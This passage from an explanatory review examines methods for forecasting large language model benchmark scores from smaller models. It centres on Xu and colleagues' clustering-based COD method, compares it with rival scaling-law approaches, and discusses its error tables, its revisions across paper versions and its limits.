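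An anchor is most useful when its subset accuracy is at least as high as the target's, but a developer training a model stronger than any existing one doesn't have such an anchor. In the invented example, suppose the target's forecast on the subset were 95% instead of 80%. The line between the anchor at $(90\%, 72\%)$ and the endpoint at $(100\%, 100\%)$ would then give a forecast of 86% for the whole benchmark. This would imply that a model five points better than the anchor on the predictable questions scores 65% on the excluded ones, where the anchor scores 30%. The forecast of such a large gain would be based entirely on the assumption that a model with a perfect score on the subset also solves every other question.

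## How close the forecasts came for a 70-billion-parameter model

Xu and colleagues tested COD by forecasting their 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. The mean error was 1.55 percentage points, and the largest was 2.68. None of the four rival methods they tried had a mean error below 3.10 points. But COD used an existing large model, Qwen2-72B, as an anchor, and that model's own scores would have been a better forecast than those from any of the four rival methods.

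### Four rival methods

One competing method first predicts the target model's training loss. The forecaster fits a power law to the small models' losses, extends it to the target's compute, and uses a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a benchmark score. Chen et al. (2025) developed this approach in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*. One version predicts a separate loss for each source of training data, such as general text and code, and uses a small neural network to convert these losses into scores. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, its forecasts were within 10% on most benchmarks.

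Converting loss into a score works well only if models with the same loss have similar scores. In pilot experiments, Xu and colleagues found that this isn't always true. On CEval, smaller models could outscore larger ones that had reached the same training loss. They suggest that this is because a smaller model needs more training steps to reach a given loss, and the extra training may help it generalize. On GSM8K, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate scored worse at a given loss than models trained with a constant one. Differences in learning rate schedule shouldn't affect the main test, since every model in COD's series had a constant learning rate, but differences in model size could.

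Another competing method fits a single exponential curve to accuracy on the whole benchmark. It uses COD's formula without the clustering, filtering and mapping, so it is the most useful comparison for judging what those steps add.

The third method follows Hu and colleagues' PassUntil in extrapolating pass rates from repeated sampling. The fourth is a broken neural scaling law, which allows the trend to bend. With one bend, its formula is

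$$y = A + BC^{-k_0}\left(1+(C/C_1)^{1/f}\right)^{-k_1 f}$$

where $C_1$ is the compute at which the curve bends and $f$ sets how gradual the bend is. Well below $C_1$ the exponent is $k_0$, and well above it the exponent is $k_0+k_1$. This formula already has six constants to fit to eight small models, and every further bend adds three. It also can't anticipate a bend that happens only above the compute of the largest small model, which is Xu and colleagues' main objection to it.

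The table shows forecast errors in percentage points for COD and the two methods that fit one curve to the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | COD | COD without anchor | Single exponential curve | Broken scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.68 | 3.10 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 3.99 | 3.86 | 5.88 |
| BBH | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 13.05 |
| TriviaQA | 1.97 | 2.38 | 0.68 | 5.86 |
| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
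| AGIEval | 1.64 | 4.98 | 6.00 | 0.82 |
| DROP | 1.05 | 2.86 | 4.11 | 1.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.39 | 1.32 | 3.72 | 7.42 |
| **Mean** | **1.55** | **2.65** | **3.10** | **5.17** |
| **Largest** | **2.68** | **4.98** | **6.00** | **13.05** |

Among the four rival methods, the single exponential curve had the lowest mean error, and the highest was 5.29 points. Xu and colleagues call a forecast accurate if its error is below 2 points and invalid if its error is above 5. COD's forecasts were accurate on six benchmarks and invalid on none. The single exponential curve's forecasts were accurate on three and invalid on one, and the broken scaling law's were accurate on two and invalid on four.

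The single exponential curve was closer than COD on TriviaQA and MBPP, and the broken scaling law was closer on AGIEval. On MBPP, COD's error was larger by 0.67 points, or only three or four of the 500 problems. On TriviaQA, it was larger by 1.29 points, or about 230 questions. But the single curve's success on TriviaQA looks fragile, because its error there rose from 0.68 to 2.25 points when Xu and colleagues added Qwen2-72B to the fit.

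COD's average advantage over the single exponential curve is 1.54 points. If we treat the eight benchmarks as independent tests, a rough 95% confidence interval for this advantage runs from −0.1 to 3.2 points. COD is probably better, but eight benchmarks aren't quite enough to rule out chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because all eight scores come from the same model.

### How much of the gain comes from clustering

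Part of COD's advantage over its rivals comes from the anchor, which they didn't have. Xu and colleagues also report a version of COD that skips the mapping and uses the clusters' combined forecast as the score for the whole benchmark. This version needs no anchor, because only the mapping uses it. Its mean error was 2.24 points and its largest error was 5.26.

| Forecast | Uses Qwen2-72B | Mean error |
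|---|---|---|
| Single exponential curve | No | 3.10 |
| COD with mapping but no anchor | No | 2.65 |
| Qwen2-72B's own scores | Yes | 2.62 |
| COD without mapping | No | 2.24 |
| Full COD | Yes | 1.55 |

The full method halves the single curve's error, from 3.10 to 1.55 points. Clustering and filtering without the mapping reduce it to 2.24 points. Adding the mapping without the anchor, Qwen2-72B, raises the error to 2.65 points. This increase is too small to show that the mapping is harmful in general, but there is no sign here that it helps without an anchor.

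The anchor isn't enough by itself either. When Xu and colleagues added it to the single exponential curve, the mean error barely changed. The best result therefore needs both the clusters, which supply a forecast for the predictable subset, and the anchor, which helps convert that forecast into a score for the whole benchmark.

Without the anchor, COD's advantage over the single curve is 0.45 points, with a rough 95% interval of −0.6 to 1.5. Two thirds of the advantage comes from MMLU-Pro. On the other seven benchmarks, the mean errors are nearly equal, at 2.84 points for COD and 3.01 for the single curve.

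MMLU-Pro also provides the clearest evidence for clustering. About 94% of its items are in the predictable subset, so the mapping and the anchor have little effect on the forecast. COD's error on this benchmark is 1.32 points without the anchor and 1.39 with it, compared with 3.72 for the single curve. The evidence would be more convincing if several benchmarks with large predictable subsets showed the same pattern.

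A forecaster with Qwen2-72B as an anchor could assume, without fitting any curves, that the new model will score the same. Using Xu and colleagues' measurements of both models, this assumption gives a mean error of about 2.62 points, which is lower than the errors of all four rival methods and almost the same as COD's error without an anchor. Full COD's error is 1.07 points lower than that of the simple assumption, so COD adds something to the information in the anchor.

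This naive forecast did well partly because Qwen2-72B turned out to be about as capable as the target. Another model of similar size might have been much weaker or stronger. Developers also can't use a copied score to predict which of two training recipes would work better, or how a model far beyond any existing one would perform. The close match also helped COD, because the anchor gave the mapping a known point near the target's scores. COD could perform quite differently with a much weaker anchor.

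### A different architecture

In a harder test, Xu and colleagues reused the clusters they had formed with dense models to forecast the scores of a mixture-of-experts model that activates 32 billion parameters for each token. The mean error was 3.11 points, about twice the error for the dense target. The error on MBPP was 8.11 points, or about 41 of the 500 problems.

The mean error over the seven benchmarks other than MBPP was about 2.4 points. Most of the forecasts were fairly close, but the MBPP forecast would have badly misled a developer interested mainly in programming. MBPP is by far the smallest of the eight benchmarks and had one of the highest shares of outliers in the earlier clustering, so its clusters may be less reliable than the others.

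The result is also relevant to whether other developers can reuse the clusters. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues expected COD to work similarly well on mixture-of-experts models. The doubled mean error only partly supports that expectation. The architecture may have changed which items improve together, or the model's scores may have been harder to forecast for some other reason. Clustering the items again with small mixture-of-experts models would help distinguish between these explanations.

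### After a final phase of training on better data

In another test, Xu and colleagues added the final training phase that the main experiment leaves out. They trained the 70-billion-parameter target on a further trillion tokens of high-quality data while lowering the learning rate. They gave each small model a proportional amount of the same training, about 12% of its original tokens. Scores after this phase are closer to those of a finished model, which are what a developer wants to know.

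The forecasts had a mean error of 2.18 points. Forecasts for the same model in an earlier version of the paper had a mean error of 2.33 points. The table shows both sets.

| Benchmark | Measured score | Forecast in earlier version | Forecast in ICLR version | Error in ICLR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.81% | 86.88% | 93.10% | 1.29 |
| MATH | 52.68% | 49.29% | 56.35% | 3.67 |
| BBH | 85.32% | 84.66% | 83.05% | 2.27 |
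| TriviaQA | 84.05% | 79.64% | 79.29% | 4.76 |
| MBPP | 73.20% | 73.00% | 72.42% | 0.78 |
| AGIEval | 64.18% | 61.66% | 63.22% | 0.96 |
| DROP | 81.39% | 81.65% | 82.34% | 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.34% | 61.58% | 62.11% | 2.77 |

The two versions have similar mean errors, but some of their forecasts are very different. The forecast for MATH rose by 7 points, from 3.39 too low to 3.67 too high, and the forecast for GSM8K rose by more than 6 points. The measured scores did not change between versions, but the forecasts moved by 2.3 points on average. Revising the procedure can therefore change the forecasts by as much as their average error.

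The earlier 4.93-point error on GSM8K was also large relative to how often the model failed. The forecast implied that the model would fail 13.1% of the problems, but it actually failed 8.2%. When a model is close to a perfect score, an error of a few percentage points can look small even if the predicted failure rate is far off.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger errors. The first is that some of the new data closely resembled the test questions, particularly in mathematics. A little extra training can then raise scores a lot, which makes the small models' results volatile. This would fit the MATH forecast, which was off by more than 3 points in both versions but in opposite directions.

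Their other explanation is that the new data barely improved some skills, such as the general knowledge that TriviaQA tests, so scores there fluctuated instead of rising steadily. But both versions of the TriviaQA forecast were 4 to 5 points too low, which suggests a systematic difference between the small models and the large one rather than just noise. For example, the small models may have lost facts during the final phase that the large model retained. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

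Two choices by Xu and colleagues may also have contributed. They kept the clusters from before the final phase, even though the new data could have changed which questions improve together. They also used only the last checkpoint of each model instead of averaging three, which probably made the measurements noisier.

Copying Qwen2-72B's scores would have given a mean error of 2.11 points for this model, negligibly less than COD's 2.18. COD had a clear advantage over this naive forecast in the main test, but not in the more realistic one. One possible reason is that developers of commercial models, including the Qwen series, already use a final phase of this kind, so the retrained target may have been more similar to Qwen2-72B.

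### From 1.36 to 1.55

Xu and colleagues posted the COD paper in February 2025 and revised it that May and October. The October abstract still gave the mean error as 1.36%, but the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version gives 1.55%. Both figures are absolute errors in percentage points.

The figure of 1.36 doesn't match the detailed results in the earlier paper, whose table lists errors of 0.23 to 2.38 points on the eight benchmarks, with an average of 1.63. The abstract may have kept a number from older results, or someone may have swapped the last two digits. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

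The drop in mean error from 1.63 to 1.55 points is easier to explain, because the ICLR result uses Qwen2-72B as the anchor instead of the in-house model, as well as the new mapping curve. With Qwen2-72B as the anchor in both versions, the mean error fell only from 1.59 to 1.55 points.

The mean error again changed little, but the errors on some individual benchmarks changed more. With the same anchor, the error on BBH fell from 1.84 to 0.47 points, while the error on TriviaQA rose from 1.04 to 1.97. The largest error rose slightly, from 2.56 to 2.68. The mean error of about 1.6 points therefore seems fairly stable for this target, but the ranking of benchmarks by how hard they are to forecast does not.

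### What one target can establish

The comparison has some strengths. The small models and the main target share a training recipe, the benchmarks cover several kinds of skill, and the 27-fold gap in compute between the largest small model and the target is large enough to be useful in practice. Xu and colleagues report the largest error as well as the mean, which matters to a developer who can't know in advance which forecast will fail.

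The main weakness is that the eight errors are not independent tests of the method. If the 70-billion-parameter training run went unusually well or badly, many of its scores would shift together. The model after the final training phase isn't a fully separate test either, since it continues the same run. Only the mixture-of-experts model is a clearly different target, and COD's mean error was highest on that model.

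Xu and colleagues made many choices whose effects they could see on the main target, including the clustering algorithm, the fitted formula, the mapping curve and the limits for rejecting clusters. COD's error would therefore probably be higher on a new target. The higher errors in the two harder tests are consistent with this, although those tests also differed in other ways.

Xu and colleagues published their forecasts together with the results. The ICLR forecasts in particular can't count as advance predictions, because the mapping changed after an earlier version of the paper had reported the outcome. This doesn't imply that anyone tuned the new mapping to match the target, but readers can't rule out that the known result influenced the choice. A forecast registered in advance, like OpenAI's for GPT-4 or the Marin team's for Delphi, would avoid this problem.

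The forecasts also come without uncertainty intervals. A developer deciding whether to use millions of GPU-hours needs to know whether a forecast of 60% means 58% to 62% or 50% to 70%. A forecaster using COD could get a rough range with little extra work by resampling the items and their answers, leaving out one small model at a time, repeating the whole procedure and recording how much the forecast changes. This would reveal forecasts that depend heavily on a few measurements. It wouldn't capture every source of error, because all the repeated forecasts would assume that the same formula holds at much larger scale.

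Outside researchers can't easily check the results because the training data, models and evaluation code are all in-house. There appears to be no public code release or independent replication of COD. Publishing the difficulty vectors and the target model's score on each item would let others repeat the clustering, fitting and mapping without training any models.

Few groups outside large companies can afford to replicate the result from scratch, which would mean training a 70-billion-parameter target and a matching series of smaller models. A cheaper replication with a smaller target might not be a fair test, because COD is weak at forecasting targets of around 10 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less in practice, since developers mostly want forecasts for much larger models.

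## What public models show about grouping questions

Nearly all the evidence for COD comes from models that only ByteDance can examine. With public models, anyone can compare weaker and stronger models on each item in a benchmark. Wu and Lo built a forecasting method on such comparisons, and several 2026 studies track individual items but don't forecast from groups of them. None of this work tests COD, but it gives some idea of how stable groups of items are and why an item's score can fall as models improve.

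### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo designed their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, to forecast a sudden rise in accuracy on a multiple-choice test, using only models that come before the rise. They used the 56 public models on which they had found opposite trends for easy and hard questions.

The method scores each answer by the model's confidence instead of marking it right or wrong:

$$s = -(1-p)^2$$

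Here $p$ is the probability a model gives the correct option, rescaled so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to 100%. A model scores 0 if it puts all its probability on the correct option and −0.56 if it splits its probability evenly over four options. A question's difficulty is its average score over all models below the emergence threshold, the level of training compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply.

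Wu and Lo sort the items by difficulty and cut the list into three equal groups. They then fit a polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group and another to the hard group. The easy group gets a degree-5 polynomial, which can rise, dip and rise again. The hard group gets a degree-2 polynomial, which can fall and then recover. They extend both curves past the threshold and average them:

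$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{\text{easy}}(x) + F_{\text{hard}}(x)\right)$$

Wu and Lo leave the middle group out of the forecast because they expect the overall score to lie between those of the other two groups. They convert the result into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the models below the threshold. Finally, they shift the whole forecast up or down so that its average over those models matches the models' average measured accuracy.

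Wu and Lo compared their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, with a sigmoid (a standard S-shaped curve) fitted to overall accuracy. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the coming rise. On arithmetic problems, the sigmoid's forecast looked reasonable but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich predicted. Wu and Lo also judge their method better on Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian. On an analogies test, Slice-and-Sandwich somewhat overestimated the rise, while the sigmoid forecast a flat line. Wu and Lo show these results only as plots and report no forecast errors, so we can't say whether the method usually misses by 2 points or by 10.

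### A threshold chosen with hindsight

Wu and Lo located the threshold by hand, looking for the point where accuracy jumps. It was about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs for MMLU, $6 \times 10^{22}$ for arithmetic and $2 \times 10^{23}$ for Persian-QA. They left the larger models' scores out of the fits but used them to choose where the fits should end. A forecaster working before the jump would not know whether it was close or whether it would come at all.

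The choice of curve also depends on whether the forecaster expects a jump. Wu and Lo did not find the opposing trends on three tests without emergence, including ARC's science questions. Most groups improved steadily, and on two of the tests the easiest and hardest groups stayed flat, so a curve designed to dip and recover is not justified for these tests.

The forecasts were fairly robust to a lower cut-off, with some exceptions. When Wu and Lo lowered the MMLU cut-off to $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the degree-5 curve no longer captured the trend. A degree-3 curve still worked on MMLU but was too flat on Persian-QA at every cut-off they tried. Degree 7 for easy items and degrees 4 and 6 for hard ones also forecast poorly. Without the larger models' scores, a forecaster would have had little basis for picking the right degree.

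Such sensitivity is normal for polynomials outside the range of their data. Suppose the models in the fit range from $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the score runs from 0 to 1. Two degree-5 curves that never differ by more than 0.001 within this range of compute can differ by 0.04 at $10^{23}$ FLOPs and by 0.22 at $3.2 \times 10^{23}$. Two degree-2 curves that agree as closely can differ by at most 0.003 and 0.006 at the same two points. Polynomials are also not bounded, so one that keeps rising eventually forecasts an accuracy above 100%.

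On MMLU, the easy curve was too high and the hard curve too low, so averaging them cancelled much of the error. Wu and Lo present this as a strength of the method, but the two errors may not be similar in size on another test.

### Dips that COD would throw away

COD is built to exclude some of the trends that Slice-and-Sandwich relies on. One of the easiest MMLU questions asks which food is made from cacao seeds. Wu and Lo list the probability of the correct answer, chocolate, for three Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. It was 37% for the model with 70 million parameters, 71% at 160 million and 32% at 1 billion. COD's formula can only rise with compute, so a cluster of such questions would fit it badly and probably fail COD's test for clear growth.

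Wu and Lo argue that dips like this are systematic, which would mean that COD discards useful information. In their account, small models first learn a misleading shortcut on hard questions, such as ignoring the word "not", and larger models then overcome it.

Sorting the questions could also produce part of the pattern. Small models that can't work out any of the answers may still share biases, such as a tendency to pick certain kinds of option. Questions would then land in the easy or hard group depending on whether these biases lead to the correct option. Models with the most typical biases would do best on the easy group and worst on the hard one. If the smallest and largest models in the fit are less typical, the easy group would show a hump and the hard group a matching dip, without any change in ability. This is related to the regression to the mean that can bias COD's clusters. Wu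 and Lo could test for it by using some model families to sort the questions and plotting the scores of others.

The dips also depend on the scoring. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct option, without rescaling, no group got worse with scale on arithmetic or Persian-QA. With plain accuracy, the hardest groups stayed near zero and no longer showed a clear recovery. The early recovery on hard questions is therefore a shift of probability among the listed options, which the sampled pass rates used in COD don't capture. COD excludes tests scored by option probabilities, while Slice-and-Sandwich requires them, so the two methods are hard to compare on the same test.

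Equal groups are cruder than clusters because questions with the same average score can have very different trajectories. The 56 public models differ in training data and design as well as compute, so a bend in their combined trend may reflect which model families happen to be large.

### Low scores are not always flat

The vision-language study by Zhao and colleagues gives a better idea of whether groups of items are reproducible. They gave 3,978 questions about high-resolution images to five series of models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and varied the image size. They used average accuracy to sort each question's trajectory through a series into an easy, responsive or low-scoring group. The low-scoring group held 30.7% of the trajectories. They call this group "ceiling bound" because they think scale has stopped helping, although its scores are near the floor.

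To check the groups, they assigned each trajectory using half of its model and image sizes, then measured it on the other half. On that second half, accuracy was 7% to 9% in the low-scoring group and 51% to 55% in the responsive group, depending on the series. Each time the product of model size and the number of image tokens (the pieces a model divides an image into) doubled, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points in the low-scoring group and 3.1 to 4.6 points in the responsive one. So the groups differ in both difficulty and response to scale, and the difference isn't just noise from the sorting.

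But many low-scoring items are not flat. In a stricter analysis of 15,830 trajectories, Zhao and colleagues looked for items whose probability of a correct answer stayed low and barely changed with scale. Only 9.5% qualified, compared with 34.1% that had low average accuracy. About three quarters of the low-scoring trajectories failed the stricter test, mostly because the probability rose or fell too much. This supports COD's approach of grouping items by trajectory instead of average difficulty.

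It is also harder to tell whether an item is flat than whether it is hard. When Zhao and colleagues corrected for guessing and again split the model and image sizes into two halves, only 65% to 70% of the items that looked flat on one half also looked flat on the other, while at least 97% of them were still hard. The measured trend of a single item is noisy, which is a reason to forecast groups instead.

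Skill labels would be a poor substitute for measured trajectories. The low-scoring group contained 42.2% of the trajectories for reasoning questions and 26.5% of those for perception questions, so each label covers questions with different trajectories. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the questions by six skills and six kinds of scene, and fitted the error that would remain at unlimited scale for each pairing. Skill explained 37% of the variation in this error and scene 8%, but the highest errors occurred in particular combinations of the two. For reasoning about aerial images, the fitted error was 78%, compared with an average of 23% for scene reasoning overall.

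The low-scoring groups also overlap between series, but far from completely. About 18% of the questions were in the low-scoring group for all five series, while a typical series had about 31% of the questions in its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that others could reuse COD's clusters, but a developer who reused another series' groups would place many of the hard questions correctly and a substantial minority incorrectly.

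The percentages are weak evidence about pretraining, because the study also varied image size, and the larger models in a series often had different image encoders or training data. It is safer to conclude that items can fall into reproducible groups that respond differently to scale, and that average accuracy is a rough way to find these groups.

### Gains and losses that cancel

A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when its results on many individual questions change. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, gave five public video models the same questions with increasing numbers of frames from each video. When they doubled the input for one model from 128 to 256 frames, its accuracy on 786 questions fell by only 0.6 points, but its answers to 23 questions went from right to wrong and 18 went from wrong to right.

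The losses were much larger over a wider range, from no video to 64 frames. Across four sets of questions, four models got between 12.5% and 25.5% of the items right with less video but wrong with more. Picking the best number of frames for each item would have raised accuracy by 8.8 to 18.9 points over the best single setting.

The arithmetic behind this applies to any kind of scale:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share gained} - \text{share lost}$$

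A 2-point rise in an average score could come from gaining 2% of questions and losing none, or from gaining 12% and losing 10%. COD's clusters can also hide such losses, because each cluster's curve is an average. COD limits this by setting a maximum distance from the cluster's centre, which excludes items with very different vectors.

Sun and colleagues also compared 64 evenly spaced frames with 64 randomly chosen ones. Accuracy was almost identical, but 37 questions changed between right and wrong, nearly as many as the 41 that changed when the number of frames doubled. Much of what looks like an effect of scale could therefore come from showing the model slightly different frames.

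The models mostly gave one greedy answer per question, which exaggerates such changes. COD's 300 sampled answers per question would often show only a small change in pass rate. The rates of gain and loss in the video study are therefore a poor guide to how often pass rates fall as pretraining compute grows.

Sun and colleagues also found that an item's early trend barely predicted its later one, with a correlation of −0.16 between the two slopes. The same result in pretraining would be a serious problem for COD, whose forecasts depend on early trends continuing. But the result may not carry over, because adding frames doesn't make a model more capable, and after a certain point the extra frames may contain nothing relevant to the question. Xu and colleagues could check the equivalent correlation using their difficulty vectors and the target's scores on each item.

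The model and the procedure also affect which items move. Two video models shared only 33 of the 190 questions that at least one of them got right with less video and wrong with more, though this was more than twice the overlap expected by chance. A benchmark's overall mixture can be reproducible even when the labels on individual items change. When Sun and colleagues repeated one experiment but loaded the video differently, the potential gain from choosing frames per item stayed at 8.8 points, while 20% of the items changed trajectory type.

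### Pass rates that fall in stronger models

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PassUntil, came closest to measuring COD's difficulty vectors on public models. They used three sets of six models, one from the Qwen3 series, one from the Qwen2.5 series and one from a mixture of families, and ordered the models in each set by accuracy on the test. They sampled 20 answers per item from each model on six benchmarks, three of which COD also uses.

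For every item, Hu, Liang and colleagues fitted the closest curve that never falls. If a stronger model has a lower pass rate than a weaker one, the fit replaces both with their average. For example, pass rates of 10%, 40%, 30% and 80% become 10%, 35%, 35% and 80%. The fitted curve shows where along the series an item's pass rate rises and how abruptly. They then flagged items whose pass rates fell by more than sampling noise could plausibly explain, with a cut-off meant to flag at most 5% of items whose true pass rate never falls. The table shows the share of items flagged.

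| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |

A curve that only rises fits most MATH items reasonably well, but it doesn't fit about half the items in GPQA. COD's outliers are consistent with this pattern on the two benchmarks that can be compared, making up 2.7% of items in MATH and about 12% in TriviaQA. With 300 answers per model, as in COD, smaller declines would be detectable, so the shares of flagged items would probably be higher.

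Mixing families made little difference on MMLU, but it raised the share on GSM8K from 3.8% or 8.9% to 28.1%. This supports COD's use of a single recipe. Part of the increase may be due to how the models were ordered. The paper is inconsistent about whether GSM8K had its own order or shared one with MATH. If they shared one, the strongest model on MATH would come last even though it was only third on GSM8K.

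Some declines come from faulty answer keys. In one GSM8K problem, Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM to 11 PM. The right answer is 1,800, but the key gives 360, which would be correct if he stopped at 11 AM. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gave the key's answer in 19 of 20 attempts. The three largest models answered 1,800 every time, so they scored zero. In an MMLU question, two options name the same fallacy, one of them in Latin, and models that chose the Latin name got no credit.

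COD would probably treat such items as outliers, which keeps them from distorting a cluster. Hu, Liang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and don't report how many of the flagged items are faulty.

They also used the trajectories to choose 100-item subsets that separate strong models from weak ones. One result is relevant to COD's rule of keeping only clusters that rise clearly. They added up the score gains from each Qwen3 model to the next. When they chose the items using the same Qwen3 models, the subset's total gain was 2.9 times the whole benchmark's on GPQA and 6.1 times on PopQA. When they chose the items using the mixed families, the ratios fell to 1.5 and 3.3.

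Some of that drop comes from real differences between families, and the rest comes from losing the advantage of choosing items and measuring them on the same answers. This bias should be smaller for COD's filter because it evaluates whole clusters and uses 15 times as many answers, but it would be in the same direction.

These results apply to pretraining forecasts more easily than the video results do, because the models differ in size and the answers are sampled. They are still not a direct test, because the Qwen2.5 models had instruction tuning and Qwen3 ran in its non-thinking mode, while COD's models had no instruction tuning. Six models are also few for judging a trend. When Hu, Liang and colleagues used only three of the six, up to a third of GPQA's items switched between flagged and not flagged.

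### Easy questions as a guide to hard ones

*Item Response Scaling Laws* is the only 2026 study of individual questions discussed here that follows them through pretraining under controlled conditions. It covers 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. One of its experiments is relevant to COD's subset-to-full mapping.

The experiment split each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half. It estimated a model's general ability from the easy half alone and used that estimate to predict how the model's scores on the hard half would grow with compute. In the examples shown, the predictions followed the measured curves closely. This suggests that performance on one group of items can help predict performance on another, as COD requires.

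However, the method had already estimated the difficulty of the hard items from models trained on five of the data mixtures. COD has no such estimates for items that every small model fails. The experiment also measured the probability of the correct option in multiple-choice tests, which is informative even when a model would never choose that option. The experiment therefore supports using an existing large model as an anchor more than it supports a mapping fitted to small models alone.

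## How forecasts that do not cluster questions compare

Xu and colleagues compared COD with four other methods. The best of the four used a single curve for the whole benchmark and had a mean error of 3.10 points. Other teams have forecast their own models' scores without clustering questions, and some report smaller errors.

### One power law per benchmark

The simplest of these forecasts comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the following curve to each of twelve benchmarks:

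$$-\log Q = AC^{-\alpha}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They estimated the guessing score from ten tiny models, each trained with less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs.

Undoing the rescaling gives COD's formula with $c = 0$ and a floor $g$ that the forecaster measures in advance. The two methods therefore use almost the same curve, and the main difference is that COD fits it to clusters.

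Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the curve to runs between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, then forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of that upper limit. The errors averaged 2.03 points and ranged from 0.51 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.59 on GSM8K.

A broken scaling law with six constants had a mean error of 2.54 points. It and the simpler curve were each closer on six of the twelve benchmarks, but the broken law had the largest error, 8.07 points on GSM8K. The simpler curve's forecasts were also generally steadier when Krajewski and colleagues changed the compute limit for the fit.

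Forecasts that go through an intermediate loss did worse than either curve. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors of 1.5 points for the power law and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. These averages match five of the multiple-choice tests rather than all twelve. The researchers attribute the gap to errors that build up across the two fits. That may be right, but the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so a poor choice of curve could be part of the problem.

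### Why one curve may have been enough

Krajewski and colleagues had an easier forecasting problem than COD's, so their mean error of about 2 points without clusters doesn't show that clustering is unnecessary. The biggest difference is how far each forecast had to extrapolate in compute. COD's target used 27 times as much compute as the largest small model, while some of the runs that Krajewski and colleagues held out used only 1.2 times as much as the limit for the fit.

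Mixing unlike items may add little error over such short distances. In the earlier invented example with one easy and one hard item, COD's formula fits the average for the three smallest models almost perfectly. Its forecast is only 0.2 points too low at 4 times the compute of the largest of those three, but 4 points too low at 16 times and 14 points too low at 64 times.

Krajewski and colleagues also dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because low scores were noisy. This removes the flat start of the curve, but a developer then needs several models that already beat chance. When they trained a second series on C4, a dataset of general web text, scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance, so those tests had no trend to fit.

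Every run in the main test used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute determined both model size and the amount of data. The ratio is also nearly constant in COD's model series, which helped both methods. For runs with other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues used a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, and its mean error on held-out runs was 1.82 points. They also had far more data for each constant they estimated. Their experiments covered 48 levels of compute and their main curve has two constants, whereas COD estimates four constants per cluster from eight models.

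How far ahead a single curve can forecast also depends on the benchmark. To forecast the largest Pythia model's score on GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues needed to include models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. On MATH, the fitted exponent was already stable when the fit stopped at about a thousandth of the target's compute. A formula with more constants, which had separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted the smaller models' GSM8K scores more closely but wasn't much better at forecasting the largest model's score.

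Krajewski and colleagues also point out that a benchmark's accuracy combines the trends of many individual items, and they suggest dividing benchmarks by item difficulty to learn when a score should be predictable. This is close to COD's first step, but they propose it as a diagnosis rather than a forecasting method.

### Which failures clustering could repair

Lourie and colleagues are much more pessimistic about single curves, since they found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). This conflicts with the Apple team's result less than it seems to. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight-line relation between a task's score and a transformed validation loss (loss on text outside the training data), so they counted S-shaped improvement as a failure, and the Apple team's curve is itself S-shaped. The 39% is also a count of trend shapes, so we can infer little from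 it about how large the forecast errors would be.

Clustering could help most with tasks that improve abruptly or whose scores rise and fall, provided these shapes come from mixing items that scale differently. Fitting a separate curve to each cluster would keep items that improve early from obscuring those that improve late. If some items get worse with scale, putting them in their own cluster would make the other clusters easier to forecast. But COD would discard the falling cluster, and the subset-to-full mapping would have to account for it. If all the items stay at chance until they improve together, clustering can't help.

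Noisy and trendless tasks are harder to repair. Lourie and colleagues compared two earlier studies that shared ten tasks. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The forecaster would need a wider range of models, since regrouping the questions adds no new measurements.

Clustering also can't make a trend carry over from one experimental setting to another. CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly in one of the two studies but both rose and fell in the other. The studies ran this test with different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options, any of which could change which questions are easy, so clusters from one study might not suit the other. Clustering can't fix faulty labels either. Lourie and colleagues excluded a test called SIQA because one study's evaluation software contained incorrect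 answers.

Forecasts can also fail when they use loss as a stand-in for scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, and the one that appeared better depended on whether they measured validation loss on web text or computer code. COD avoids this problem by using compute, but so does any single curve that relates accuracy directly to compute.

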